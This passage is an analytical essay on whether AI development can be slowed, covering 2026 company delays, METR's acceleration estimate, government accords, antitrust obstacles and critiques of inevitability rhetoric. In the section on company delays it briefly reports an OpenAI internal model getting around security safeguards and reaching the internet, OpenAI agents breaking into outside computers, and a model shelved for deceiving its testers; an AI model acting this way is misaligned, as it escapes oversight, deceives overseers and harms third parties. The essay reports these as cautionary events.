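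Barnett and colleagues would count Japan as a failure, because the controls didn't last. Grace thinks it is a mistake to treat a temporary delay as no delay at all. In 1974, leading biologists called for a halt to some experiments with recombinant DNA, which combines genes from different organisms, because they feared creating dangerous microbes. They met at Asilomar in California the following year, agreed on precautions, and resumed most of the work. People now use the technique worldwide, for example to make insulin. The biologists didn't stop the technology for good, but they got the time they had asked for to work out how to do the experiments safely.

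## What happened when AI companies and governments tried to slow down

In September 2026, the heads of the leading American AI companies asked for time, as the biologists at Asilomar had. The most direct evidence so far about whether anyone can slow AI down is what they and their governments have done since.

If the technology is unstoppable in the strong sense, no leading developer will give up anything important to slow down at such a moment. If one does, its rivals will fill the gap at once, and the field will advance as fast as before. Only actions, such as postponing a training run or withholding a model, can test these predictions, because a company can call for caution in public and race anyway.

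A few months of company decisions could count against the claim Amodei made in January, that nobody can stop AI or even substantially slow it. They can't test the claim that powerful AI will arrive eventually, which is compatible with any pace of development in the autumn of 2026. A slowdown wouldn't contradict Barnett and colleagues either, because they already concede that people can delay a technology.

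### From the pause letter to the call to slow down

In March 2023, the month OpenAI released GPT-4, the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking all AI labs to stop training more powerful systems for at least six months. It asked governments to impose a moratorium if the labs refused. More than 30,000 people signed. No leading lab announced a pause, and no government imposed one. Elon Musk, who had signed the letter, announced his own AI company, xAI, that July.

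A believer in inevitability would have predicted this, but most signatories had no control over a lab, so the letter mainly showed that companies could ignore outsiders. A pause is also hard to recognize. In April 2023, Sam Altman said that OpenAI was not training GPT-5 and would not for some time, but the company was between large training runs and had not agreed to pause.

Amodei still thinks the idea made little sense in 2023, because nobody could say what to do with the extra time. Models then could not deceive people or carry out cyberattacks to any significant degree, and he compares studying their alignment to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He is probably right that researchers learn more about dangerous behavior from systems capable of it. But governments could have used the time to write laws and develop inspection methods, which takes years and doesn't require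 a powerful model.

In 2026, some of the people who run AI labs asked for a slowdown. The Times of Israel's *Anthropic boss urges AI slowdown* reports that Anthropic called in early June for developers to slow or suspend their work. According to an account from Fudan University, an Anthropic proposal of this kind was strictly limited and asked the leading labs to coordinate on slowing or pausing training to gain time for alignment work. In late July, Altman said that developers might have to voluntarily slow down a little so that society could catch up. More than 1,000 employees of frontier AI companies, including Amodei, petitioned the US government to help "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development."

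The technology industry was not united behind them. According to The AI Daily Brief, nearly every major technology company had signed a different letter days before the petition, asking the Trump administration to protect open-source AI. Nvidia and Microsoft led that effort, OpenAI joined after a short delay, and Anthropic did not sign. The two letters don't strictly contradict each other, but open-source AI is the hardest kind to slow down because nobody can recall a model once it is published.

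On September 12, Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which proposed three steps:

1. Each frontier company gives outside evaluators continuing access, similar to an employee's, so that they can check whether it keeps its safety commitments.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with help from their governments where the law makes this difficult.
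3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify that the other side complies.

Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for anyone else. Berkowitz (2026) reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs call for slowdown in AI development* that Altman agreed the industry should slow down and promised evaluators the same access, while Musk wrote "Dario is right." Berkowitz also noted that Anthropic is a major customer for Musk's data center capacity.

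None of them was proposing to stop. Amodei wrote that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress," and that progress would still seem fast. In the second part of the essay, published on November 30, he called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable." He gave three reasons: authoritarian states must not build AI first, AI's benefits are great, and he believes that people can build it safely. These are mostly reasons for not wanting to stop, and only the first has much to do with feasibility, because it assumes that authoritarian states would carry on. He added that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely.

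His position did change between January and September, though less than the headlines suggested. In January he allowed for a slight moderation, which would use up some of the democracies' lead over China. By September he wanted the whole industry to slow down, and thought that "even an extra year or two" before models became critically capable could greatly reduce the danger. He thinks powerful AI may be a year or two away, so that would be a substantial delay. He gave two reasons for the change: how fast AI had begun to improve AI, and the attack by OpenAI's agents in July. Neither is evidence that slowing down had become easier, so he seems to have decided that it was necessary and then looked for a way to do it.

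### What the companies delayed

OpenAI acted first, saying in August that it would slow the development of its newest model, Astra, because of cybersecurity concerns. In September it delayed training its most powerful models after an internal model got around security safeguards and reached the internet without permission (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*). Late that month it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Its safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model fell short of OpenAI's standards in alignment tests (Reuters, 2026, *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*). OpenAI released a later version, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

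On November 30, Anthropic postponed pre-training its next model until at least January 2027 to work on safety and security. Amodei stressed that no incident had forced the decision. As an experiment, Anthropic will also wait 14 days after training a model that "advances the frontier" before using it in research meant to improve its successors. Lotz reports that both companies have acknowledged that such delays put them at a competitive disadvantage. Also on November 30, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed limits on how far AI should surpass human intelligence, which could be adjusted over time.

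These delays count against the first prediction, since two of the strongest developers held something back before any rival had agreed to match them. But they don't all count equally. OpenAI's delays in September followed failures in its own models, and a company in any industry might withhold a product that failed its tests. The default forecast should already include such ordinary product safety. Anthropic's delay is closer to a special effort, because nothing had gone wrong.

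It is also harder to measure, because outsiders don't know when Anthropic would otherwise have started the run. If the company had planned to start in early December, it has given up about a month, but a planned start in February would mean it has given up nothing. Pre-training is only the first stage of making a model, so the company can keep improving its existing models in the meantime.

Suppose a company finishes a frontier model every 90 days and uses each one to help develop the next. If the 14-day waiting period stopped that research completely, each cycle would take 104 days, and progress would continue at 87 percent of its former pace. The slowdown would be smaller in practice because researchers can keep using the previous model while they wait. The rule would therefore have a limited effect, and Amodei presents it as a first step toward a speed limit.

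OpenAI also delayed its sale of shares to the public. Altman said it would wait until the company could "make confident safety decisions," though it was reportedly seeking at least $30 billion from private investors at the time. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) notes that on the same day, September 29, OpenAI presented products designed to make AI more persistent and independent. During Altman's speech, The New York Times reported that people inside OpenAI had raised safety concerns months before its models started breaking into other organizations' computers, and that executives had dismissed those concerns.

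### Was anyone actually slowing down?

The best evidence that the industry was still accelerating is METR's estimate that progress at Anthropic had doubled in speed. METR based the estimate on the company's internal data, which it examined between mid-August and late October, and on interviews with about 15 employees. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) quotes METR as saying that Anthropic's models had progressed as much on benchmarks in the past year as in the two years from October 2023 to October 2025.

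The estimate is uncertain. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) points out that METR's estimates of the acceleration ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times, depending on how it analyzed the benchmarks, and that the figure was only 1.4 times when it included other companies' models. Much of the evidence also concerns tasks with clear answers that a computer can grade, and progress on messier work might be slower. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) adds that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative, saying it could help other developers go faster.

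Most of the year that METR measured came before Amodei's September essay, and all of it came before the delay he announced in November, so the finding doesn't prove that he was speeding up while calling for a slowdown. It is more useful as a baseline. If METR repeats the exercise in autumn 2027 and finds that progress is as fast as it was in 2026, or faster, the attempt to pace it will have failed.

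METR attributed the acceleration mostly to AI's help with research, and was confident that growth in training compute did not explain it. A cap on the size of training runs might therefore leave much of the acceleration in place. Anthropic's 14-day rule covers a very short time, but it does apply to AI's help with research.

Google's releases are the best evidence for the second prediction, that rivals fill any gap. The testing firm Artificial Analysis (2026) reports in *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* that Gemini 4 Neon, released on November 18, was Google's fourth model in seven weeks. Another of the four, Gemini 4 Carbon, reached the top of the firm's index on October 28, the same month OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra.

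Google could hardly have built these models in response to OpenAI's decision, though, since it would have needed to start work on them much earlier. It would probably have released them anyway. The sequence shows that one company's delay doesn't stop the rest of the field. A single company's restraint would be useless if a rival sped up to take advantage, but the sequence doesn't show that this happened. OpenAI also lost little by waiting. When Neon came out, Artificial Analysis ranked it third, behind models from Anthropic and OpenAI.

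Spending has not slowed either. By late October, Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle had committed more than $3 trillion to future spending, mostly on data centers, equipment, energy and leases, as The Next Web (2026) reported in *Big Tech has now committed more than $3 trillion to the AI build-out*. Some of the leases run for 30 years. These commitments give the companies a strong reason to oppose any limit that would leave the data centers idle. But a data center can also earn money by running existing models, so a rule against the largest training runs would reduce the value of these investments without destroying it.

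Competition from Chinese developers is the hardest problem for any American slowdown. Chinese companies make the best models with downloadable weights, which are some months behind the leading American models. If American companies paused for longer than that and Chinese companies kept their present pace, the Chinese companies would catch up. They would catch up more slowly if their progress depends mostly on learning from American methods and products, rather than on their own ideas. They probably rely on both, so the United States would lose little of its lead in a delay of weeks, but a delay of years would need Chinese agreement.

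### What governments agreed to

President Trump answered Amodei's call the next day. He said that "very negative forces" were raising fears about things that would not happen, and that he wanted to preserve America's lead over China because "whoever wins AI wins," The Times of Israel reported. His government had set up a security review of advanced models in early August, but companies take part voluntarily. The main measures since then differ in who accepted them and in whether they limit the pace of development:

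| Measure | Accepted by | Legal force | Limit on pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| US–China dialogue and incident channel (September 25–26) | Both governments | Diplomatic agreement, no penalties announced | None |
| White House Accord on Super Intelligence (September 29) | President Trump and six companies | None | None |
| Paris Call for AI Safety and Security (November 9) | Six countries and ten companies | None | None |
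| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act (September) | Nobody yet; a bill in Congress | None unless it passes | Ban on superintelligence, pause in advanced development |

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed a "super intelligence" safety accord with Trump. The term makes the accord sound more ambitious than it is, because Trump has ordered federal agencies to use it instead of "artificial intelligence." *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four layers of control: companies should monitor their models during training and use, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, have an outside auditor check it too, and have an independent board committee oversee all of this. The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set safety standards.

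The accord allows that these measures might one day become law, but it creates no new legal requirements. Trump called it "morally binding." His adviser David Sacks treated it as the solution, while Amodei told reporters that it was only "a start," according to Basu. A company can double its pace of development and still comply with the accord. The outside audits could still be useful later, because any agreement to slow down would need someone to verify it, and the auditors would already know the companies.

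The agreement with China is modest too. In the announcements quoted in ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), the White House promised a dialogue on risks and benefits, with the next exchange by November, and "a bilateral communication channel for SI incidents." The Chinese State Council used almost the same words but kept the term "AI" instead of "SI." ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) reports that the two countries also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications.

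A hotline between governments lets one ask the other what is happening after an accident, but it doesn't let either see into the other's data centers. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed on their hotline in 1963 and kept building warheads. Still, they also signed the test ban treaty that summer, so a modest first agreement can be followed by others.

Six countries, including France and Canada, signed the Paris Call, as did ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. They promised to share alerts about serious incidents and to allow outside testing "where appropriate," but set no deadlines or common limits on risk. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign, as The Next Web (2026) noted in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth*. Any of those four could therefore keep racing even if every signatory kept its promises.

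Only the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September, would stop any AI development. It would outlaw superintelligence and systems with certain "precursor" traits, pause advanced development and create a federal Department of Artificial Intelligence (Reason, 2026, *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI*). Congress has not passed it. In November, Casar named a narrower goal for the next Congress, a ban on recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI.

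Amodei has moved toward that narrower goal from the industry side. His November essay sets out five principles for a law. Companies would have to assess risks, submit to tests and audits, and accept embedded evaluators. The law would also limit how fast frontier AI advances, so that AI does not come to improve itself without human guidance. He wants any federal law mainly to set minimum standards, so that states can go further. A politician who wants to ban superintelligence and an executive who wants to build it carefully could therefore support some of the same clauses. Lotz expects the balance of power in Washington to shift soon and reports that calls for new restrictions are growing.

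Some binding laws already exist. Since January 2026, for example, California's SB 53 has required large AI developers to publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents. But neither SB 53 nor any of the agreements above limits how fast a company may improve its models.

### Competition law as an obstacle

American antitrust law may make a slowdown harder. It generally bars competitors from agreeing to limit production, and an agreement among AI companies to train less could look like such an agreement. This is part of what Amodei meant when he wrote that some forms of coordination were "legally challenging."

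On September 18, within a week of his essay, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that their leaders' public support for slowing down amounted to an illegal agreement. The Associated Press (2026) reported in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown* that Amodei had asked the government for a narrow waiver so that companies could discuss safety, while Altman had said that safety work did not have to wait for one. In November, nonprofits including Public Citizen sued several of the same companies to make them stop developing the most advanced models.

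The subscribers may lose, since executives can each support a policy in public without having agreed on anything. But the threat of such cases gives company lawyers a reason to discourage the coordination a joint slowdown would require, and executives an excuse for not trying. The companies' critics sometimes overlook that part of what keeps developers racing is a rule Congress wrote to protect consumers. Congress could write an exception, so this part of the race isn't inevitable. When the US Chamber of Commerce asked antitrust experts about an exemption in November, most opposed a formal one but welcomed guidance from regulators, which might be enough for companies to discuss safety standards.

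### Caution or commerce?

Dave Karpf, who often analyzes technology executives' manifestos, thinks Amodei is sincere but puts his business ahead of his concern. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026), he writes that Amodei was "not worried enough to delay going public." He agrees with Amodei that commercial pressure makes the risks worse, and writes that "nothing about the AI future is inevitable" because regulation can change what companies find profitable. But he objects to letting the companies design that regulation. He thinks Amodei's proposals all benefit Anthropic, which was ahead in the race, and that the company can revise them once they get in its way.

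Other critics suspect self-interest. The investor Chamath Palihapitiya said that Amodei was making the case for ending open source and concentrating power in Anthropic. EconoTimes' *Big AI wants to slow down AI research* (2026) suggests several ways the leading companies could gain from a slowdown. A voluntary slowdown might put off a strict law such as the Sanders bill. Expensive safety standards and limits on chip exports could keep smaller and Chinese competitors from catching up. The companies could use the time to earn back what they had spent. If progress was leveling off anyway, they could also cite safety as the reason.

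METR's findings make the last suggestion hard to believe, at least for Anthropic. Progress there was speeding up, and METR found no shortage of data or computing power that would prevent it from speeding up further. The idea that Anthropic wants to avoid legislation is also hard to reconcile with Amodei's November essay, in which he asks for a federal law and says he wants states to be free to go further. However, a company could support a moderate law to prevent a ban.

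The charge about competitors is stronger. Export controls would hold back Chinese rivals and do Anthropic relatively little harm. Fortune (2026) reported in August that Amodei had answered the general accusation that Anthropic seeks rules to protect itself. He said the company tries hard to make proposals that slow down frontier companies while helping smaller ones, and that many of the rules it supports exempt companies with low revenue or small training budgets. This is a reasonable answer for start-ups, but the exemptions don't help a company that is just behind the leaders and large enough for the rules to apply.

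Karpf's most detailed objection is to the embedded evaluators. Bank supervisors have power because the government sends them and can impose heavy fines, whereas Anthropic can invite or dismiss its evaluators as it likes. He also asks who would pay them, since an evaluator who earned a fifth as much as the engineers at the next desk would eventually apply for a job at the company. He compares the arrangement to the accounting firm Arthur Andersen's auditing of Enron, the energy company that collapsed in 2001.

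METR's report is an early test of this, with mixed results. METR takes no payment for its work, though AI companies give it free use of their models. It told the public that Anthropic's August risk report "overall understates the level of acceleration," which a captured auditor would probably have avoided. But Anthropic decided how much of the evidence readers could see. METR could tell them only roughly what the redactions covered and whether its findings depended heavily on the redacted evidence. A legal right to publish, or to report in full to a government agency, would answer much of Karpf's objection.

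A slowdown can also be both sincere and profitable. In the model by Roussel and colleagues, the side that is confident of its lead has the most reason to pause, so we should expect the leading companies to be the first to favor a pause. That makes their motives suspect, but the slowdown can still be valuable, because a delay that suits the companies is more likely to last than one that depends on self-sacrifice.

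Even if the companies mean well, the delays so far seem too small to matter. If Anthropic's progress has doubled in speed and the 14-day rule cuts that speed by at most 13 percent, the company would still be moving more than 1.7 times as fast as a year earlier. A month's delay in pre-training is short compared with the extra year or two that Amodei says he wants.

The coming months should help show which interpretation is right. If Anthropic still has unsolved safety problems in January and Google has just released a better model, continuing to wait would suggest that Anthropic has really changed course, while starting to train would suggest that it was protecting its position. Amodei's support for legislation will be easier to judge once a bill includes a speed limit that Anthropic's lobbyists can defend or try to weaken. Anthropic could also let its evaluators publish the run's original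 planned start date. If the companies' intentions are good but their measures are too small, the next measurement of their pace will show little change.

### Which claims look weaker now

Events in 2026 counted most against the claim that no leading company will ever slow down first. OpenAI and Anthropic each held something back that year without a guarantee that anyone would follow. These were short delays by companies near the front, so they are weak evidence about whether a company would accept a long delay, or one that made it lose the lead. But they show that anyone who argued in 2025 that competition made even short delays impossible was wrong.

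The claim that rivals will fill any gap has more support. Google kept releasing models, data centers are still going up, and Chinese developers are close enough to benefit from a long American pause. But so far there is no clear case of a company speeding up because another had slowed down. In September the opposite happened, at least in words, when Amodei promised access for evaluators and Altman then did the same.

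Nobody has yet tested whether governments could substantially slow the technology. The White House and the Chinese government both treat AI as a contest, and neither has accepted a limit on the pace of development. The events of 2026 therefore mostly show what happens by default, when a few executives act alone, under legal threat, while the US president tells them to keep winning. It is reasonable to predict from these events that governments won't act in time, but they aren't an example of governments trying to slow AI and failing.

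The record provides less evidence about whether catastrophe is inevitable. Companies that shelve a model because it deceives its testers are responding to warnings, which is somewhat reassuring. But if The New York Times is right that OpenAI's executives dismissed warnings, the company responded only after its models had begun to attack outside systems.

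## Readings of the texts and the charge of quasi-religious belief

Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, whose companies postponed some of their work in 2026, have also written some of the best-known descriptions of AI as unstoppable. Several scholars have studied how texts like these make a future sound inevitable and who gains when they do. Other critics call the belief in powerful AI a religion, and AI executives have made the same charge against people who fear the technology.

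### How executives make a future sound settled

Barkett (2026), in *The Compulsory Imaginary*, compared two essays from the autumn of 2024, Altman's *The Intelligence Age* and Amodei's *Machines of Loving Grace*. Altman's has about a thousand words and Amodei's about ten thousand, and both tell a general audience how much good powerful AI could do. Barkett used critical discourse analysis, which means reading closely for what the wording takes for granted and what it leaves out. He found four moves in both essays:

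- The writer disowns the role of prophet and then prophesies anyway.
- He presents AI as the next stage of history, so that it no longer looks like the result of decisions.
- He admits a risk but absorbs it at once into an optimistic story.
- He describes a future that depends on companies like his own, while hardly mentioning the company.

Altman sums up decades of research in three words, "deep learning worked." Barkett points out that this omits the investors, the rival methods and the bets, as if the technology had simply happened. Amodei writes that he dislikes AI leaders who talk like prophets leading people to salvation, and then predicts that AI could double the human lifespan and cure most mental illness.

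Some of these readings are more convincing than others. "Deep learning worked" could also describe a gamble that paid off. Altman writes that the path to the Intelligence Age is paved with "compute, energy, and human will", which makes it depend partly on people's choices and not only on laws of nature. The main passage that Barkett cites for inevitability in Amodei's essay is about democracy and the rule of law. Amodei thinks humanity was already heading toward them, "if not inevitably, then at least as a statistical tendency", and a believer in inevitability would leave out that qualification.

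Nothing a writer says can count against a reading that treats boasts as prophecy and disclaimers as a prophet's trick. Barkett sees this danger and proposes counting a hedge as real only if it narrows the claims that follow it. He thinks Amodei's opening disclaimers fail this test, but Amodei goes on to list five limits on what intelligence can achieve, including slow experiments and missing data. Barkett accepts the list as a real analytical effort but thinks its purpose is to make the predictions look calculated.

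Barkett concludes that these companies' position pushes them toward this way of writing, because two competitors with different cultures produced essays with the same structure. Two essays are too few to show that. He chose them because they belong to the same genre and appeared within weeks of each other, and any two chief executives describing the benefits of their own product would probably write similar things. A stronger test would include essays by executives in other industries and by AI researchers with nothing to sell. Barkett concedes that imitation and market pressure may explain part of the similarity, and that his method can't show whether readers believe the essays.

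Amodei's January 2026 essay, which falls outside Barkett's sample, fits the second move better than the essay Barkett studied does. It opens with a film scene about surviving "technological adolescence", calls the transition inevitable, and later imagines the same story playing out on thousands of worlds. But it fits the fourth move badly, because its commercial interest is plain without discourse analysis. Amodei mentions Anthropic throughout, says that its valuation rose more than sixfold in a year, and blames the trillions of dollars at stake for politicians' failure to restrain AI.

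### Three manifestos and a theory of hype

*The Stories We Govern By*, by Ninell Oldenburg and Gleb Papyshev, covers a wider range of opinion with an equally small sample. They chose one text from each of three camps: MIRI's *The Problem*, the investor Marc Andreessen's *Techno-Optimist Manifesto*, and the research philosophy of DAIR, an institute focused on the harm AI does now and founded by the computer scientist Timnit Gebru. They asked what future each text describes, which groups win and lose, what role science plays, and how much people can still change.

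Oldenburg and Papyshev found determinism in the positions of MIRI, Andreessen and DAIR. MIRI considers extinction almost certain unless governments halt the technology. Andreessen expects markets and invention to bring prosperity as long as nobody obstructs them. DAIR explicitly opposes deterministic stories, but Oldenburg and Papyshev think it tells one too, in which AI will inevitably deepen inequality unless communities organize against it.

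The finding about DAIR is useful because critics of inevitability seldom examine their own side. But all three positions include an "unless" or an "as long as", so none of them is fatalistic. Oldenburg and Papyshev use "deterministic" so broadly that they apply it even to the European Union's AI Act, because the law sorts systems into risk classes in advance. Their stronger criticism is that each camp presents its own remedy as the only one. A reader can accept MIRI's account of the danger and still wonder whether something short of a worldwide halt would reduce it.

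In *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence*, Belsunces Gonçalves (2025) drew on a larger but unsystematic collection of statements by AI leaders. He coined the term "deep hype" for promises to transform civilization at some undefined time. Ordinary hype fades when a product promised soon disappoints, but nobody can check a promise with no date, so investors keep paying. He describes nine kinds of uncertainty that help sustain deep hype, from what AGI means to who would govern it, and calls the resulting belief "not unlike faith."

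His best evidence is that AGI has no settled definition. OpenAI says its mission is to ensure that AGI benefits all of humanity, but its agreement with Microsoft reportedly defined AGI as a system that could generate at least $100 billion in profits. A company that can choose between definitions can announce success early or delay the announcement.

Belsunces Gonçalves has weaker evidence for his claim that shifting dates keep investors interested while sparing AI companies from being held to account. In 2011, Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, gave AGI an even chance of arriving by 2028. In the autumn of 2024, Altman wrote of superintelligence in "a few thousand days" and Amodei said powerful AI could come as early as 2026, or much later. In 2025, DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, spoke of 2030. But these are four people using different terms, and three thousand days from Altman's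 essay would end in December 2032. Their dates are closer together than those in most expert surveys. Anyone will also be able to check Legg's fifteen-year-old forecast in two years.

### Who gains from inevitability?

The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the large technology companies, asks who benefits when people talk as if AGI were on its way. It thinks such talk gives the debate "a veneer of inevitability", because if one company doesn't build AGI, another will. Investors then keep paying for data centers, and governments have an excuse to leave existing systems unregulated. Nurses who want a say in how hospitals use AI, and parents who oppose facial recognition in classrooms, lose influence to AI experts. A promised technology can also be used to justify almost any present harm. Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, has dismissed the climate effects of data centers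 on the grounds that people aren't organized to solve climate change anyway and that AI has the best chance of doing so.

In *The Politics Of Superintelligence* (December 2025), O'Sullivan calls this process "the manufacture of inevitability." He writes that when technology leaders say nobody can stop progress, they mean "you can't stop us." He observes that the loudest prophets of superintelligence are building the systems they warn about. In his account, their warnings make them look indispensable, and the race justifies their spending.

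Critics made much the same argument about an earlier wave of technology. MIT Technology Review's *Prophets of Inevitability* (1998) mocked forecasters of the digital age who collected lecture fees and book contracts by telling the public what was coming. It pointed out that household refrigerators have electric motors instead of burning gas because the electric power industry influenced consumers decades earlier. It also criticized a Forbes article that described how electronic tracking was destroying privacy and concluded that people should "let the chips fall where they may." The European Union has since passed a strict data protection law, so governments could do more than the Forbes article assumed. But companies also track people far more closely than they did in 1998, so the fatalists were right that privacy would shrink.

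A speaker's stake in a claim is a good reason to check it, but it doesn't show whether the claim is true. A roofer earns money if you believe your roof leaks, and you can find out whether it does by looking in the attic.

Self-interest also explains the views of only some people who expect powerful AI soon. Jacob Coxon left Anthropic before his shares had vested, and Yoshua Bengio urges researchers to quit the companies. O'Sullivan's best example of self-interest is OpenAI, whose board fired Altman in November 2023 over concerns about his candor. Employees threatened to leave, Microsoft offered to hire them, and Altman returned within days. O'Sullivan concludes that the affair was about profit and never about saving humanity. Financial interests did prevail, but the directors who fired Altman put an enormous amount of money at risk, so profit can't have been everyone's motive.

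The AI Now Institute supported its suspicion with evidence about what AI could do in early 2025, and some of that evidence now looks weak. It cited a survey in which 76 percent of AI researchers thought that scaling up existing methods was unlikely to produce AGI. They may still be right, since developers have changed their methods as well as scaling them up. But the institute also endorsed the view that AI can't create anything and only remixes what people have made, which is hard to maintain after Claude's work on the Riemann hypothesis.

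### A short history of the religious comparison

In *The Religion of Technology* (1997), the historian David Noble argued that Western inventors had hoped since the Middle Ages to recover the perfection Adam lost, and he counted AI researchers among them. The religion scholar Robert Geraci, in his 2008 article "Apocalyptic AI", compared popular books by Ray Kurzweil and the roboticist Hans Moravec with ancient Jewish and Christian apocalypses. In both sets of texts, people feel alienated from a corrupt world, expect a new one, and hope to enter it in purified bodies. For Moravec, this meant copying human minds into machines.

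The programmer Maciej Ceglowski brought the comparison to a wider audience in a talk, Idle Words' *Superintelligence* (2016). He set out six premises of the argument that superintelligence is coming and dangerous, and accepted some of them, but found the argument weak. He also thought people persuaded by it should hesitate, because a belief in godlike machines and eternal life looks so much like a religion from the outside.

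Meghan O'Gieblyn, an essayist who lost her evangelical faith and then became absorbed in Kurzweil's books, wrote about the resemblance in *God, Human, Animal, Machine* (2021). According to Fisher and Severini, she found a possible direct link between the Singularity movement and Pierre Teilhard de Chardin, a French Jesuit who believed the universe was evolving toward a final unity. In 2024, Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres grouped seven movements under the acronym TESCREAL: transhumanism, Extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. They traced these ideas to eugenics and argued that their promise of utopia excuses harm to people now.

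The science writer Adam Becker's *More Everything Forever* (2025) describes an "ideology of technological salvation", in which people only have to align AI and avoid the apocalypse, and technology will do the rest. Farrell (2025), reviewing the book in *The Same Old Fantasies Behind AI and New Technology*, adds a comparison with Renaissance alchemists, who promised gold and long life and found an emperor to pay for the research. Lindsay (2025), in *AGI Eschatology and Security Scatology*, finds the current level of excitement suspicious.

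These critics emphasize different things, but they and others allege six main features:

- a fixed end toward which history is moving
- salvation or doom, with little in between
- an elect who understand what is coming
- beings with godlike powers
- dates that move as they approach
- immunity to disproof

### Accusers and accused

Amodei has accused two groups of quasi-religious thinking. In 2024 he called it dangerous and quasi-religious for AI leaders to see themselves as saviors. In January 2026 he criticized "doomerism", by which he means the belief that doom is inevitable, which he calls "both a false and self-fulfilling belief", and more generally quasi-religious thinking about AI risk. In a footnote, he says that prophecies of salvation and doom are unhelpful for much the same reasons.

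He names nobody, but makes two complaints about some of the people who were most prominent in 2023 and 2024. The first is that their language resembled that of religion or science fiction. He is badly placed to make it, since his own essay opens with a scene from the film *Contact*, takes a heading from *2001: A Space Odyssey*, and ends by appealing to humanity's spirit and soul. The second is a serious objection that people can answer only with evidence: that they called for extreme actions without the evidence to justify them.

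Amodei also blames this style of talk for a political backlash, after which policymakers lost interest in the risks. But later in the essay he gives another explanation, that there is too much money to be made from AI for even simple restraints to succeed. If so, calmer warnings might not have worked any better.

He calls the transition to powerful AI inevitable in the same essay. This is consistent with denying that doom is inevitable, because a technology can be certain to arrive while its results remain open. But he applies his objection that believing in inevitable doom helps bring it about only to other people's claims of inevitability. If the objection is right, his own claim that powerful AI is inevitable should also help bring it about.

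Luke Drago applied the comparison to people who want to speed up AI development. He called his reply to the founders of Mechanize *Technocalvinism*, after the Protestants who believed that God had already decided whom to save. The name also suits how hard the founders work. Farrell recalls Max Weber's theory that fear of damnation drove Calvinists to work hard and accumulate capital. Mechanize's founders are likewise working hard to bring about a future they consider inevitable.

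Andreessen made the charge against the pessimists in 2023, when he called the movement concerned with AI risk an apocalypse cult. Fisher and Severini quote him dividing pessimists into "naive ideologues" and "self-interested opportunists."

People accused of quasi-religious belief have answered in various ways. When a documentary maker asked Kurzweil whether God exists, he replied, "Not yet." He wrote more seriously in 2005 that being a Singularitarian is "not a matter of faith but one of understanding", but followers of many religions would say the same about their own beliefs. Andreessen's manifesto includes the sentence "we are not Utopians." Amodei writes of his own warnings that "nothing here is intended to communicate certainty or even likelihood."

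Eliezer Yudkowsky gave the most useful answer to the charge of quasi-religious belief in a 2007 post, *Reversed Stupidity Is Not Intelligence*. He pointed out that the existence of flying saucer cults is very little evidence about whether aliens exist, because such cults would form either way. He wrote that an honest critic should argue against "the best arguments of the strongest advocates."

### Does a resemblance count against a belief?

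Thelot (2026) argues in *The AI Apocalypse* that warnings about AI matter less for policy and are more interesting as an expression of ancient anxieties, a conclusion that many critics only imply. Thelot's reason is that predictions about AI follow a pattern common to most apocalyptic prophecies: a fallen world, a warning, a time of troubles, a threat to everyone, a rescue and a paradise.

The pattern fits Yudkowsky well, since he has hoped for immortality if people get AI right and expects extinction if they get it wrong. Bengio's letter asks people to leave dangerous projects but promises no paradise, so the pattern fits him poorly. It also fits cases that have nothing to do with religion. Thelot's own example of a secular rescue is scientists diverting an asteroid at the last second. An asteroid helped to kill the dinosaurs, and in 2022 NASA changed the orbit of a small one by crashing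 a spacecraft into it. The scientists who warned about mirror bacteria also described a threat to everyone that few people understood, and hardly anyone calls them a cult.

A religious origin doesn't make an idea false either. Georges Lemaître, who proposed in 1931 that the universe began as a single "primeval atom", was a Catholic priest. The astronomer Fred Hoyle disliked the theory partly because it reminded him of Genesis. Most physicists came to accept the theory after 1965, when two radio astronomers reported the faint radiation it had led some to expect.

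Still, the resemblance to religion is some evidence against the warnings. Thelot mentions a Wikipedia list of more than 200 dates on which people expected an apocalypse, and the world has not ended. How much this should lower anyone's estimate depends on how often true warnings sound religious too. Suppose, with invented numbers, that someone gives the AI warnings a 10 percent chance of being right, that 80 percent of false warnings of doom sound religious, and that 60 percent of true ones do too, since an accurate warning of extinction has to mention the end of the world. Noticing the resemblance should then lower the estimate from 10 percent to about 8 percent. The estimate would fall to 1 percent only if true warnings sounded religious one-eleventh as often as false ones.

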